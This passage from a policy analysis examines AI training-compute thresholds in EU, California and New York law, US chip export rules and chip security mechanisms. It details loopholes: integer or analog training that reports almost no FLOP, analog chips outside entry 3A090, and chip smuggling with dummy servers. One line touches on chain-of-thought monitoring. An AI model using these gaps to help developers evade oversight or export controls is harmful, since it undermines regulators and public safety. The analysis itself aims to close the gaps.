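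The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Operations counted |
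|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | $10^{25}$ | Floating-point |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $10^{26}$ | Integer or floating-point |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Integer or floating-point |

Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would reach the European threshold in about 12 days.

### Do integer operations count?

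Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers store these numbers in two parts, a string of digits and an exponent, much as scientists write $6.02 \times 10^{23}$. Integer arithmetic doesn't fit this definition, which the Digital Omnibus did not change.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Multiplying two 4-bit floating-point numbers therefore counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit ones, and a developer can't lower the total by switching to a lower-precision floating-point format. But on a literal reading, only floating-point operations count, so a developer who switched to 4-bit integers would have almost nothing to report in Europe.

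This gap makes little difference now, because developers train nearly all large models in floating-point formats. It would matter more if they began training on chips like Intel's Loihi 2, which calculates with integers. A model trained that way could exceed California's threshold while its count under the EU's Act stayed close to zero. However, the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, might read the definition more broadly.

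New York's original wording was the most flexible. It counted "computational operations", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and that phrase might have covered unusual hardware. Legislators dropped it when they adopted California's definition.

### Counting from the chips

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training computation. One starts from the hardware:

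$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved}.$$

The guidelines apply this to an image diffusion model trained for 200,000 A100-hours. If each chip could perform $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second and ran at half that speed, training used about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so it works equally well for a transformer, a recurrent model or a diffusion model. It does assume that the chip has a peak rate in FLOP per second and that the developer knows what fraction of that rate training achieved.

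### Counting from the model

The other method adds up the operations that the architecture requires. If a layer multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $y = xW$, the multiplication takes 2 operations per weight.

Training then works backwards from the error $E$ in the model's prediction. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size in each layer:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\,W^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial W} = x^{\top}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}.$$

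The left-hand one passes the error down to the layer below, and the right-hand one shows how to change the weights. Each takes another 2 operations per weight, which brings the total to 6 per weight for every token. A model with $N$ weights that trains on $D$ tokens therefore needs

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Developers who are short of memory often discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per weight instead of 6. The guidelines let developers leave the recomputation out of their totals, so an estimate based on hardware could be a third too high unless the developer corrects it.

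The rule also leaves out the calculation of attention scores between pairs of tokens, because it involves no weights. In a typical transformer with vectors of length $d$ that trains on texts of $n$ tokens, this calculation adds roughly $n/(12d)$ of the rule's total. With $d$ = 8,192, it adds about 8% for texts of 8,192 tokens and 133% for texts of 131,072 tokens.

The guidelines seem to contain a mistake. They allow the shortcut when a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, which is true of practically every language model. The study they cite, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, compares a twelfth of the context with the length of the model's vectors instead. A developer who followed the guidelines literally and trained only on very long texts could fail to count more than half of the operations. Most training uses shorter texts, so the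 undercount would usually be much smaller.

### Four models on paper

The table applies the rule to three imaginary models. The last row shows what happens if someone forgets the loops in the third.

| Model | Calculation | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Mixture of experts: 50 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | $6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13})$ | $9 \times 10^{24}$ |
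| Looped 8 times: 20 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | $6 \times 8 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{13})$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| The looped model, with the loops ignored | $6 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{13})$ | $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ |

The dense model's estimated training computation is 10% below the European threshold. The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be as high as $1.17 \times 10^{25}$.

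If the mixture of experts had a trillion parameters in total, using that number instead of the number of active parameters would make the answer 20 times too high. The Commission offers the $6ND$ shortcut only for "some dense" transformers and defines $N$ as the total number of parameters. But its general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, gives the right answer. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the AI Act, lists complex architectures as a difficulty and calls for standard methods.

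The looped model uses every weight eight times per token, which puts it over the threshold. But the total depends on the training method, because some methods save time by working backwards through only the last few loops. With eight loops forwards and two backwards, each weight would take part in 8 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 24 operations per token instead of 48, and the total would fall to $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, below the threshold. An outsider who knew only the number of parameters and tokens couldn't tell which of these figures was right.

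A spiking model trained on GPUs is a fourth, easy case. By the $6ND$ rule, converting a Qwen model into the smaller SpikingBrain model, which has 7 billion parameters, took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for 150 billion tokens. Training the original Qwen model took far more. The guidelines tell developers who start from existing weights to include the computation that produced them. For example, the count for DiffusionGemma, which Google converted from its own Gemma 4, includes the computation used to train Gemma 4. The guidelines treat changes by a different company separately.

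For models that keep learning, the guidelines ask developers to monitor total training computation throughout the model's life, including after release, so the count doesn't depend on training ever ending. But a recital in the Act mentions only computation "prior to deployment", which leaves some doubt about whether learning during use counts. If thousands of customers' devices each learned separately, it would also be hard to decide whose computation to count.

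### Analog training may leave nothing to count

Each use of an analog crossbar with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does work that would take a digital chip about 2 million operations. The crossbar does this work using electrical currents rather than integer or floating-point arithmetic. The only digital steps are converting 1,000 inputs into voltages and 1,000 output currents back into numbers, which a developer could argue amounts to 2,000 operations. The developer would then report a training run equivalent to $10^{26}$ FLOP as about $10^{23}$.

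The hardware method fails for analog chips because they have no true FLOP rate, although manufacturers often advertise an equivalent one. The architecture method is easier to adapt because it depends on the model's size, training data and training procedure, which stay the same when electrical currents do the multiplying. Lawmakers could define total training computation as the number of digital operations needed to perform the same calculation.

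That definition would work for analog chips that train a known model by backpropagation. It would be much harder to apply to the mortal computers Hinton described, whose makers might not know exactly what the machines compute. A machine that learned by a different rule would also need its own formula in place of the 6.

In Europe, this change would probably require new legislation. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, but the definition of an operation is in Article 3. Lawmakers have time to act, because developers still mostly use digital hardware to train models for analog chips, and running a finished model on an analog chip does not affect the count of operations used to train it.

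### The same ability for less computation

The proxy problem is more urgent. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. European negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. If the trend has continued since then, a model that needed $10^{25}$ FLOP at the time would need only

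$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^{36/8}} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}$$

today, far below the threshold.

A change of architecture could speed up gains in training efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computation, so small experiments would have understated it. If a successor to the transformer had a similar advantage, regulators could still have a correct count of training operations, but the same count would correspond to a more capable model. A threshold extrapolated from past trends could then be much too high.

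Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), also makes training computation a weaker proxy. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher but include the computation used to generate private training data. Generating data takes about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ active parameters, because the model only runs forwards. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 10 billion. Generating the text takes $10^{24}$ FLOP and training the student takes $3 \times 10^{23}$. The student's total is $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, even if training the teacher took $10^{26}$. New York's original act explicitly covered some distilled models, but California's definition has no such clause.

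### Computation after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more inference, the computation used to run a finished model. For instance, a model can write longer reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers could often train with about a tenth of the computation and compensate with somewhat more than ten times as much inference. A model that would have needed $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of training could then need only $2 \times 10^{24}$, and no threshold would apply to the extra inference.

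Running a popular model takes a lot of computation. The mixture of experts in the table would use about $10^{11}$ FLOP per token. If 100 million people each had it write 10,000 tokens a day, then after 90 days running the model would have used more computation than training it.

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift towards inference could derail regulation based on training compute, but only if the inference happens after release. Developers also use inference during training, to generate practice problems and attempted solutions. The European guidelines generally count this inference if it contributes to the model's abilities. California also counts reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the longer reasoning that a customer pays for.

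Longer written reasoning does at least give chain-of-thought monitors more to read, which extra loops do not.

### Too many models above the line

More models are passing the thresholds because companies keep buying more chips. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that people expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it.

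A threshold could instead rise automatically with the largest training run so far. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's computation would capture only 14 to 16 new models each year, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when another developer trains a larger model, so a rising threshold could exempt models that are still dangerous.

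### What a law could measure instead

The AI Act's strictest rules can also apply to models below its threshold. The Commission can designate a model for them if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results and the number of users. It also allows the Commission to judge the scale of training from cost, time or energy when FLOP are not the right measure. A powerful model trained on analog chips could therefore still face those rules.

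The Commission would have difficulty finding such a model. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the FLOP threshold, but high benchmark scores alone don't currently trigger that duty. The developer of an analog-trained model could therefore stay silent until the Commission noticed the model. Its duties under a designation would begin only when the Commission notified it of the decision.

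California has no designation power. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it mentions another law as the remedy.

Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on a model's architecture or chips. In California and New York, though, the $500 million revenue test only determines which developers of frontier models have the heaviest duties. The laws would not cover a company above that threshold if its model had no operations to count, because the model would not qualify as a frontier model. A revenue test alone would miss a new company with one very capable model and few customers, and it would cover large companies that build nothing dangerous.

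California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included cost in its threshold. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the threshold as $10^{26}$ operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At 40% of an H100's peak rate, $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Those hours would cost about $140 million at $2 each but $98 million at $1.40, so an ordinary fall in prices could put a model below the cost threshold. A custom analog chip that nobody rents out would have no market price to use in this calculation.

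A regulator could measure energy with a meter, however the chips work. The same 70 million H100-hours would use about 49 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. But a limit on training energy, like a limit on energy per answer, would become less effective as chips became more efficient. A chip 70 times as efficient would need only 0.7 gigawatt-hours for the same training. Energy would be more useful as a warning sign. If a data centre draws as much power as a large training run but its owner reports almost no FLOP, the regulator should inspect it.

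Testing a model's capabilities directly would avoid all these problems with proxies, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Regulators would also have to test thousands of models to find the few that need attention. The European guidelines describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leave open the use of benchmarks in future.

### A filter with other checks behind it

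The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that developers have to plan their computation in advance, so a regulator can learn about a large model before its training ends. No capability test allows this. Thresholds also make few assumptions about a model's design. Latent reasoning doesn't hide any training operations, and the count works for recurrent, sparse, diffusion and looped models as long as developers count the operations each model actually performs.

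Critics are right that training computation below a legal threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe, and exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee oversight. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Huxiu points out that the OpenAI models that broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026 were still in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied to them.

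A threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. In Europe, a developer whose model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Nobody has a similar reason to report a dangerous model below the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare some developers that paperwork, but regulators would have to find more of the efficient models themselves.

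A better way to lighten the burden would be to keep the threshold low and require little of developers whose models are just above it, such as a notification and a short set of capability tests. The test results could then be used to decide which developers face the expensive duties. For hardware that does not compute in FLOP, the law would also need to count equivalent digital operations, or developers using that hardware would never have to send the notification.

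## How US export rules came to cover only digital AI chips

US export controls also count operations, but to measure a chip's speed instead of the size of a training run. Exporters need a government licence to ship a chip to China if it exceeds the limits in an entry called 3A090. For about a year, that entry explicitly covered analog, optical and spiking chips. A 2023 rewrite limited it to chips with "digital processing units", so a fast chip that is mostly analog may now fall outside it. This gap has mattered little so far because no analog chip comes close to a GPU at running large language models.

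### What the 2022 entry covered

Entry 3A090 first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, wanted to limit China's use of advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

To fall under the entry, a chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting its links to volatile memory, and have a performance score of at least 4,800. For digital units, the score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. For "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, it was the same rate times 8, as if every operation were 8 bits long. If a chip had both kinds of unit, its score was the sum of the two.

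The bureau defined a computing unit broadly, as anything that turns inputs into outputs, with or without adjustable weights. Its examples included artificial neurons, spiking units, analog memory, photonics and memristors (devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them).

### Scoring an analog chip under the 2022 entry

A unit performed $2N-1$ operations each time it updated its output from $N$ inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. Take a crossbar, the grid of devices that analog chips use to multiply, with 256 rows and 256 columns. Each column acts as a neuron with 256 inputs and 256 weights, so $N$ is 512 and one update counts as

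$$2 \times 512 - 1 = 1{,}023\ \text{operations}.$$

If the chip reads all 256 columns ten million times a second, the crossbar's score is

$$\frac{256 \times 1{,}023 \times 10^{7}}{10^{12}} \times 8 \approx 21.$$

About 230 of these crossbars would reach 4,800.

This method was harsh on analog chips, giving them about twice the score that ordinary counting would. A column with 256 weights performs only 511 operations, made up of 256 multiplications and 255 additions.

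But the data-transfer condition could still have left a fast analog chip outside the entry. Crossbars keep their weights in place, so the chip mainly has to send and receive activations. A vector of 4,096 eight-bit numbers is about 4 kilobytes, so sending one per token at 100,000 tokens per second would take only 0.4 GB/s. The entry covered only chips with a transfer rate at least about 1,500 times that. A designer could have left out the faster links, and the chip would have needed no licence under 3A090, however fast it computed.

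### The formula since 2023

The data-transfer condition also let fast digital chips through. NVIDIA's A800, for instance, computed as fast as its A100 but had links of 400 GB/s instead of 600. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry to cover chips with "one or more digital processing units" and introduced a new score, total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b.$$

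Here $M$ is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the formula doubles $M$ because the industry counts this as two operations. The bit length $b$ is that of the longer number being multiplied. An A100 can perform 156 trillion sixteen-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is $2 \times 156 \times 16 = 4{,}992$, just above the limit of 4,800.

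The bureau also wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips, so it added a second measure:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}.$$

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. A die is a single piece of silicon, and non-planar transistors, which advanced chips use, rise above its surface. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.0. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density. It would need a licence because the entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers some less dense chips.

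| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Units named | Digital, analog, multi-value and multi-level | Digital |
| What the score counts | All operations | Multiply-accumulates |
| Bit length | Longest input or output; analog units get a fixed 8 | Longest input to the multiplication |
| Limit for the fastest chips | 4,800 | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| Data transfer to other chips | At least 600 GB/s | No condition |

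### Why analog chips disappeared from the entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main reasons for the rewrite. Some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI, and companies needed a score that everyone would calculate the same way. One company had complained that the entry never defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide, but decided with its technical advisory committee to simplify the formula instead.

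The complaint was fair, because under a literal reading of the $2N-1$ rule, a circuit that computes $A \times B + C$ has three inputs and so counts as five operations, while its data sheet would list two. Bit length was also a problem, because the 2022 entry used the bit length of the longest input or output. Chips that multiply 8-bit numbers often add up the results in 32 bits, so this could have quadrupled a chip's score, although the bureau's own example scored 8-bit operations at 8 bits.

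Neither the replies to comments on 3A090 nor the explanation of the new formula mentions analog chips. The bureau may have dropped them on purpose or by accident while simplifying the rule. The word "digital" was already in the 2022 clauses for ordinary chips, so it may have stayed simply because the drafters kept those clauses and cut the rest. The replies also don't always match the final text. In one, the bureau states that it kept the data-transfer condition, but the new entry doesn't contain it.

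### Chips that are partly digital

The rules may cover more analog chips than the word "digital" suggests, because most analog chips also have digital circuits for steps that crossbars can't do well, such as attention. If those circuits count as a digital processing unit, a term the notes don't define, the chip meets the first part of the entry. It is then unclear whether the chip's analog parts count towards its TPP. The entry refers to the TPP of the digital units, but the definition of TPP adds up "all processing units" on the chip.

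Suppose a chip has 500 of the crossbars described above, each taking 8-bit inputs, and a small digital processor that scores 100. The table gives the chip's approximate score under each version.

| Version of 3A090 | Crossbars | Digital processor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,500 | 100 | 10,600 |
| 2023, counting all units | 5,200 | 100 | 5,300 |
| 2023, counting only digital units | 0 | 100 | 100 |

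The chip needs a licence under the second, broader reading but not under the third, narrower one. One of the 2023 notes lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips covered, which gives the broader reading some support. But digital chips can also compute in or beside their memory, so the list fits the narrower reading too, and that reading follows the wording of the entry more closely. A cautious exporter would ask the bureau to classify the chip.

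Performance density can also give odd results, because it divides a chip's total score by the area of only those dies that use modern, non-flat transistors. Suppose a designer puts the crossbars on dies with older, flat transistors and the digital circuits on a modern die of 50 square millimetres. If all units count towards the score, a chip with a total score of 2,000 would have a density of 40, far above the limit of 5.92. If the digital circuits also used flat transistors, the applicable area would be zero and the density would be undefined. Only the limit of 4,800 on the total score could then be applied.

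### Digital chips that the formula scores badly

Most of the brain-inspired chips in the earlier examples are digital, so the 2023 wording doesn't exclude them. The formula works as intended for IBM's NorthPole, which does ordinary multiplication. DeBole and colleagues report that 288 NorthPole cards together perform 115,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or about 400 trillion each, which gives a TPP of roughly 1,600. The chip measures about 800 square millimetres, so its density is around 2. A chip with that TPP needs a density of at least 3.2 to fall under even the second tier, so NorthPole is too slow for its size to be covered.

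TPP is harder to calculate for spiking chips. When a simple spike reaches a neuron, the chip adds the weight of that connection without multiplying. A manufacturer could argue that the chip performs no multiply-accumulates and therefore has a TPP of zero. The bureau could reply that adding a weight is the same as multiplying it by one and then adding it. The 2022 entry was less ambiguous because it named spiking units and counted every update.

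The formula also doesn't count the speed a chip gains by skipping work. If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its maker has to report the speed for dense ones. An event-driven chip like Loihi 2 could therefore run a model whose activations are mostly zero much faster than its score suggests.

### An older entry for neural and optical computers

A fast analog or optical chip outside 3A090 might still fall under 4A004, which covers "neural computers", "optical computers" and components specially designed for them. 4A004 has no minimum speed, and exporting these items to many countries, including China, requires a licence on national security grounds.

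The definitions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in 2023, are hard to apply to current chips. A neural computer must mimic neurons, and its hardware must be able to adjust the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data". BrainChip's Akida would fit this definition fairly well with its on-chip learning switched on. A crossbar chip that only runs weights copied from a digital model would fit less well, although those weights arguably also come from previous data.

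To count as an optical computer under the export rules, a machine has to represent data with light and use logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". Microsoft's optical computer multiplies with light but uses sensors and electronic circuits for other steps, so Microsoft could argue that it doesn't qualify. The entry could therefore cover a tiny research device that learns but leave out a much faster one with fixed weights.

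Another entry, 3A991, covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, counting all processing units, including analog ones. A chip with seven of the crossbars above would meet that threshold. But this entry by itself requires licences only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. A seller could usually ship the chip to China without a licence, unless the buyer was on a US blacklist or wanted it for a supercomputer.

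The rules also have an entry for whole computers, 4A090, and a note confirms that it includes analog computers. It doesn't close the gap, because it covers a computer only if the computer contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.

### Memory limits and chips that compute in memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, the controls apply above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of 110 square millimetres would reach that limit at 220 GB/s. GPUs for large models depend on this kind of memory, but a chip that stores all its weights in crossbars needs much less of it.

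In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy for exporting some chips, including NVIDIA's H200, to China. The bureau had normally refused these licences. It now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the memory that GPUs use to hold a model's weights. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.

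It makes sense to measure a GPU's memory bandwidth because the GPU has to fetch a model's weights from memory to generate each token. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes, so a chip at the bandwidth limit could fetch the whole model about 810 times a second. Serving one user and generating one token per fetch, it could therefore produce at most about 810 tokens per second.

On a chip that computes inside its memory, the same measure reveals very little, because the rule counts only data that moves between the chip and separate DRAM chips. One 256-by-256 crossbar uses 65,536 weights ten million times a second. A digital chip that fetched an 8-bit weight from DRAM for each use would need

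$$65{,}536 \times 10^{7} \approx 655\ \text{GB/s},$$

so ten crossbars do the work of about 6,550 GB/s of memory traffic. Their DRAM bandwidth could be zero. The comparison flatters the crossbars somewhat, since a busy GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for many requests.

Digital chips can have the same advantage. DeBole and colleagues report a total memory bandwidth of 3.7 million GB/s for their 288 NorthPole cards, or almost 13,000 GB/s per card. That is twice the limit in the 2026 rule, but none of it would count as DRAM bandwidth because NorthPole keeps its weights in memory on the chip.

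A future digital chip with a TPP of 20,000 and no DRAM could thus pass the memory test automatically, even if it generated text much faster than an H200. Other conditions might still exclude it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The amended regulation doesn't repeat that condition, but it caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An analog chip outside 3A090 wouldn't need this licence, so none of these tests would apply to it.

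### The rules in late 2026

The entry kept its 2023 limits through several amendments. According to PolicyRisk, those limits still applied in February 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected part of the entry.

The newest change concerns access to chips over the internet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The law firm lists no change to which chips 3A090 covers. If analog chips are outside that entry, a data centre could rent any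 number of them to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this rule.

A rule for chip factories narrows the gap in practice. Since January 2025, a note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added to 3A090 has required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under the entry until someone shows otherwise. One way to show otherwise is to have an approved company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An analog chip with 8 billion weights could be above or below that limit, since it would have 16 billion transistors at two per weight and 32 billion at four, before counting the digital circuits. If such a chip counted as advanced logic, its designer couldn't get it shipped to China just by telling the factory that it was analog.

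### Bringing analog chips back

The bureau could cover analog chips again without returning to the confusing 2022 formula. It could delete the word "digital" from the entry and state that a multiply-accumulate counts however the chip performs it. Each crossbar in the example would then have a TPP of

$$2 \times \frac{65{,}536 \times 10^{7}}{10^{12}} \times 8 \approx 10.5,$$

half its score in 2022. For spiking chips, the definition could treat each addition that a spike triggers as a multiply-accumulate.

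Choosing a bit length would be the hard part, because a voltage or a conductance doesn't have one. The 2022 entry used a fixed bit length of 8, which was easy to apply but could overstate a chip's precision. IBM and Micron's flash chip, for example, stores each weight at one of 16 levels, equivalent to 4 bits. The bureau could instead use the bit length of the numbers the chip converts into voltages, which a testing laboratory could check. Some optical or analog chips take inputs directly from sensors, without this conversion, so they would still need a fixed value.

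Extending the definition to analog chips is not very urgent. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote 3A090 mainly to control chips that can train advanced AI, and Büchel and colleagues, who develop analog hardware, consider it a poor fit for training. An export rule also can't stop Chinese companies from designing their own analog chips. But one commenter warned the bureau that China might explore every viable path to stay at the frontier of AI, and that the pressure to do so would grow as foreign chips improved. Changing the definition now would affect very few products, so it would cost exporters much less than changing it after fast analog chips go on sale.

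## Security features built into AI chips

An export licence covers a chip's shipment to its first owner, but the chip may later be moved elsewhere. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors.

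Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let chips provide evidence of where they are and what they are running. Most of these features need only a small digital security processor, which almost any chip could include. Checks that repeat a model's training need much more from the chip and would be hard to use on analog hardware.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of faking them at about $200. The main alternative measures how quickly a chip replies to a message:

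1. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.

Signals on the internet travel at no more than about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

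$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \times t \times 200\ \text{km}.$$

If a landmark server in Tokyo gets a chip's reply after 1.4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 140 km. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 1,760 km away, would take at least 17.6 milliseconds. A smuggler with a private radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light, could cut that to 11.7 milliseconds, still far longer than 1.4.

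An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. IAPS estimates that the method can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, probably without new hardware, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method can't locate a chip that is switched off.

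The secret key is a weak point because a smuggler who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Tokyo answer the messages while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines a fingerprint with signal delays. This method located one GPU to within 79 km and another, farther from the nearest landmark, to within 298 km.

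Researchers would have to develop new fingerprints for other kinds of chips. Analog chips might be easier to tell apart than GPUs, since each has its own pattern of errors, but their fingerprints would need updating as that pattern changed over time.

### Attestation and licences

Attestation is a signed report of what a chip is running. When the chip starts, its security processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the firmware changes. It also blocks firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. When a verifier sends a random number, the processor signs that number together with the hash. The verifier compares the hash with a list of approved hashes, and the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. The hash can also cover the model and the program that runs it.

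*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could later find.

On an analog chip, a signed hash could show which we

ights file someone loaded, but not the conductances the chip now holds. On a chip that keeps learning, the hash would be out of date after the first weight update. Attestation can therefore only partly verify the model on either kind of chip, though it can still verify the firmware.

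Under a usage licence, a regulator signs a short file containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, and the chip stops or slows down without a valid one. The chip needs a clock or counter that its owner can't reset. Bill Foster, a US congressman who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted a law to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A licence doesn't depend on how a chip calculates, so it could also work on an analog chip, provided the owner couldn't bypass the digital controller and drive the analog circuits directly.

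### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In July, Chow (2026) reported that the Senate was set to add it to the annual defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Negotiators were still working on that bill in mid-November, and Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

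The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. This demands less than Foster's licence, because a chip could report its location and keep working. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at about $12 million through 2031.

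The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement tracking.

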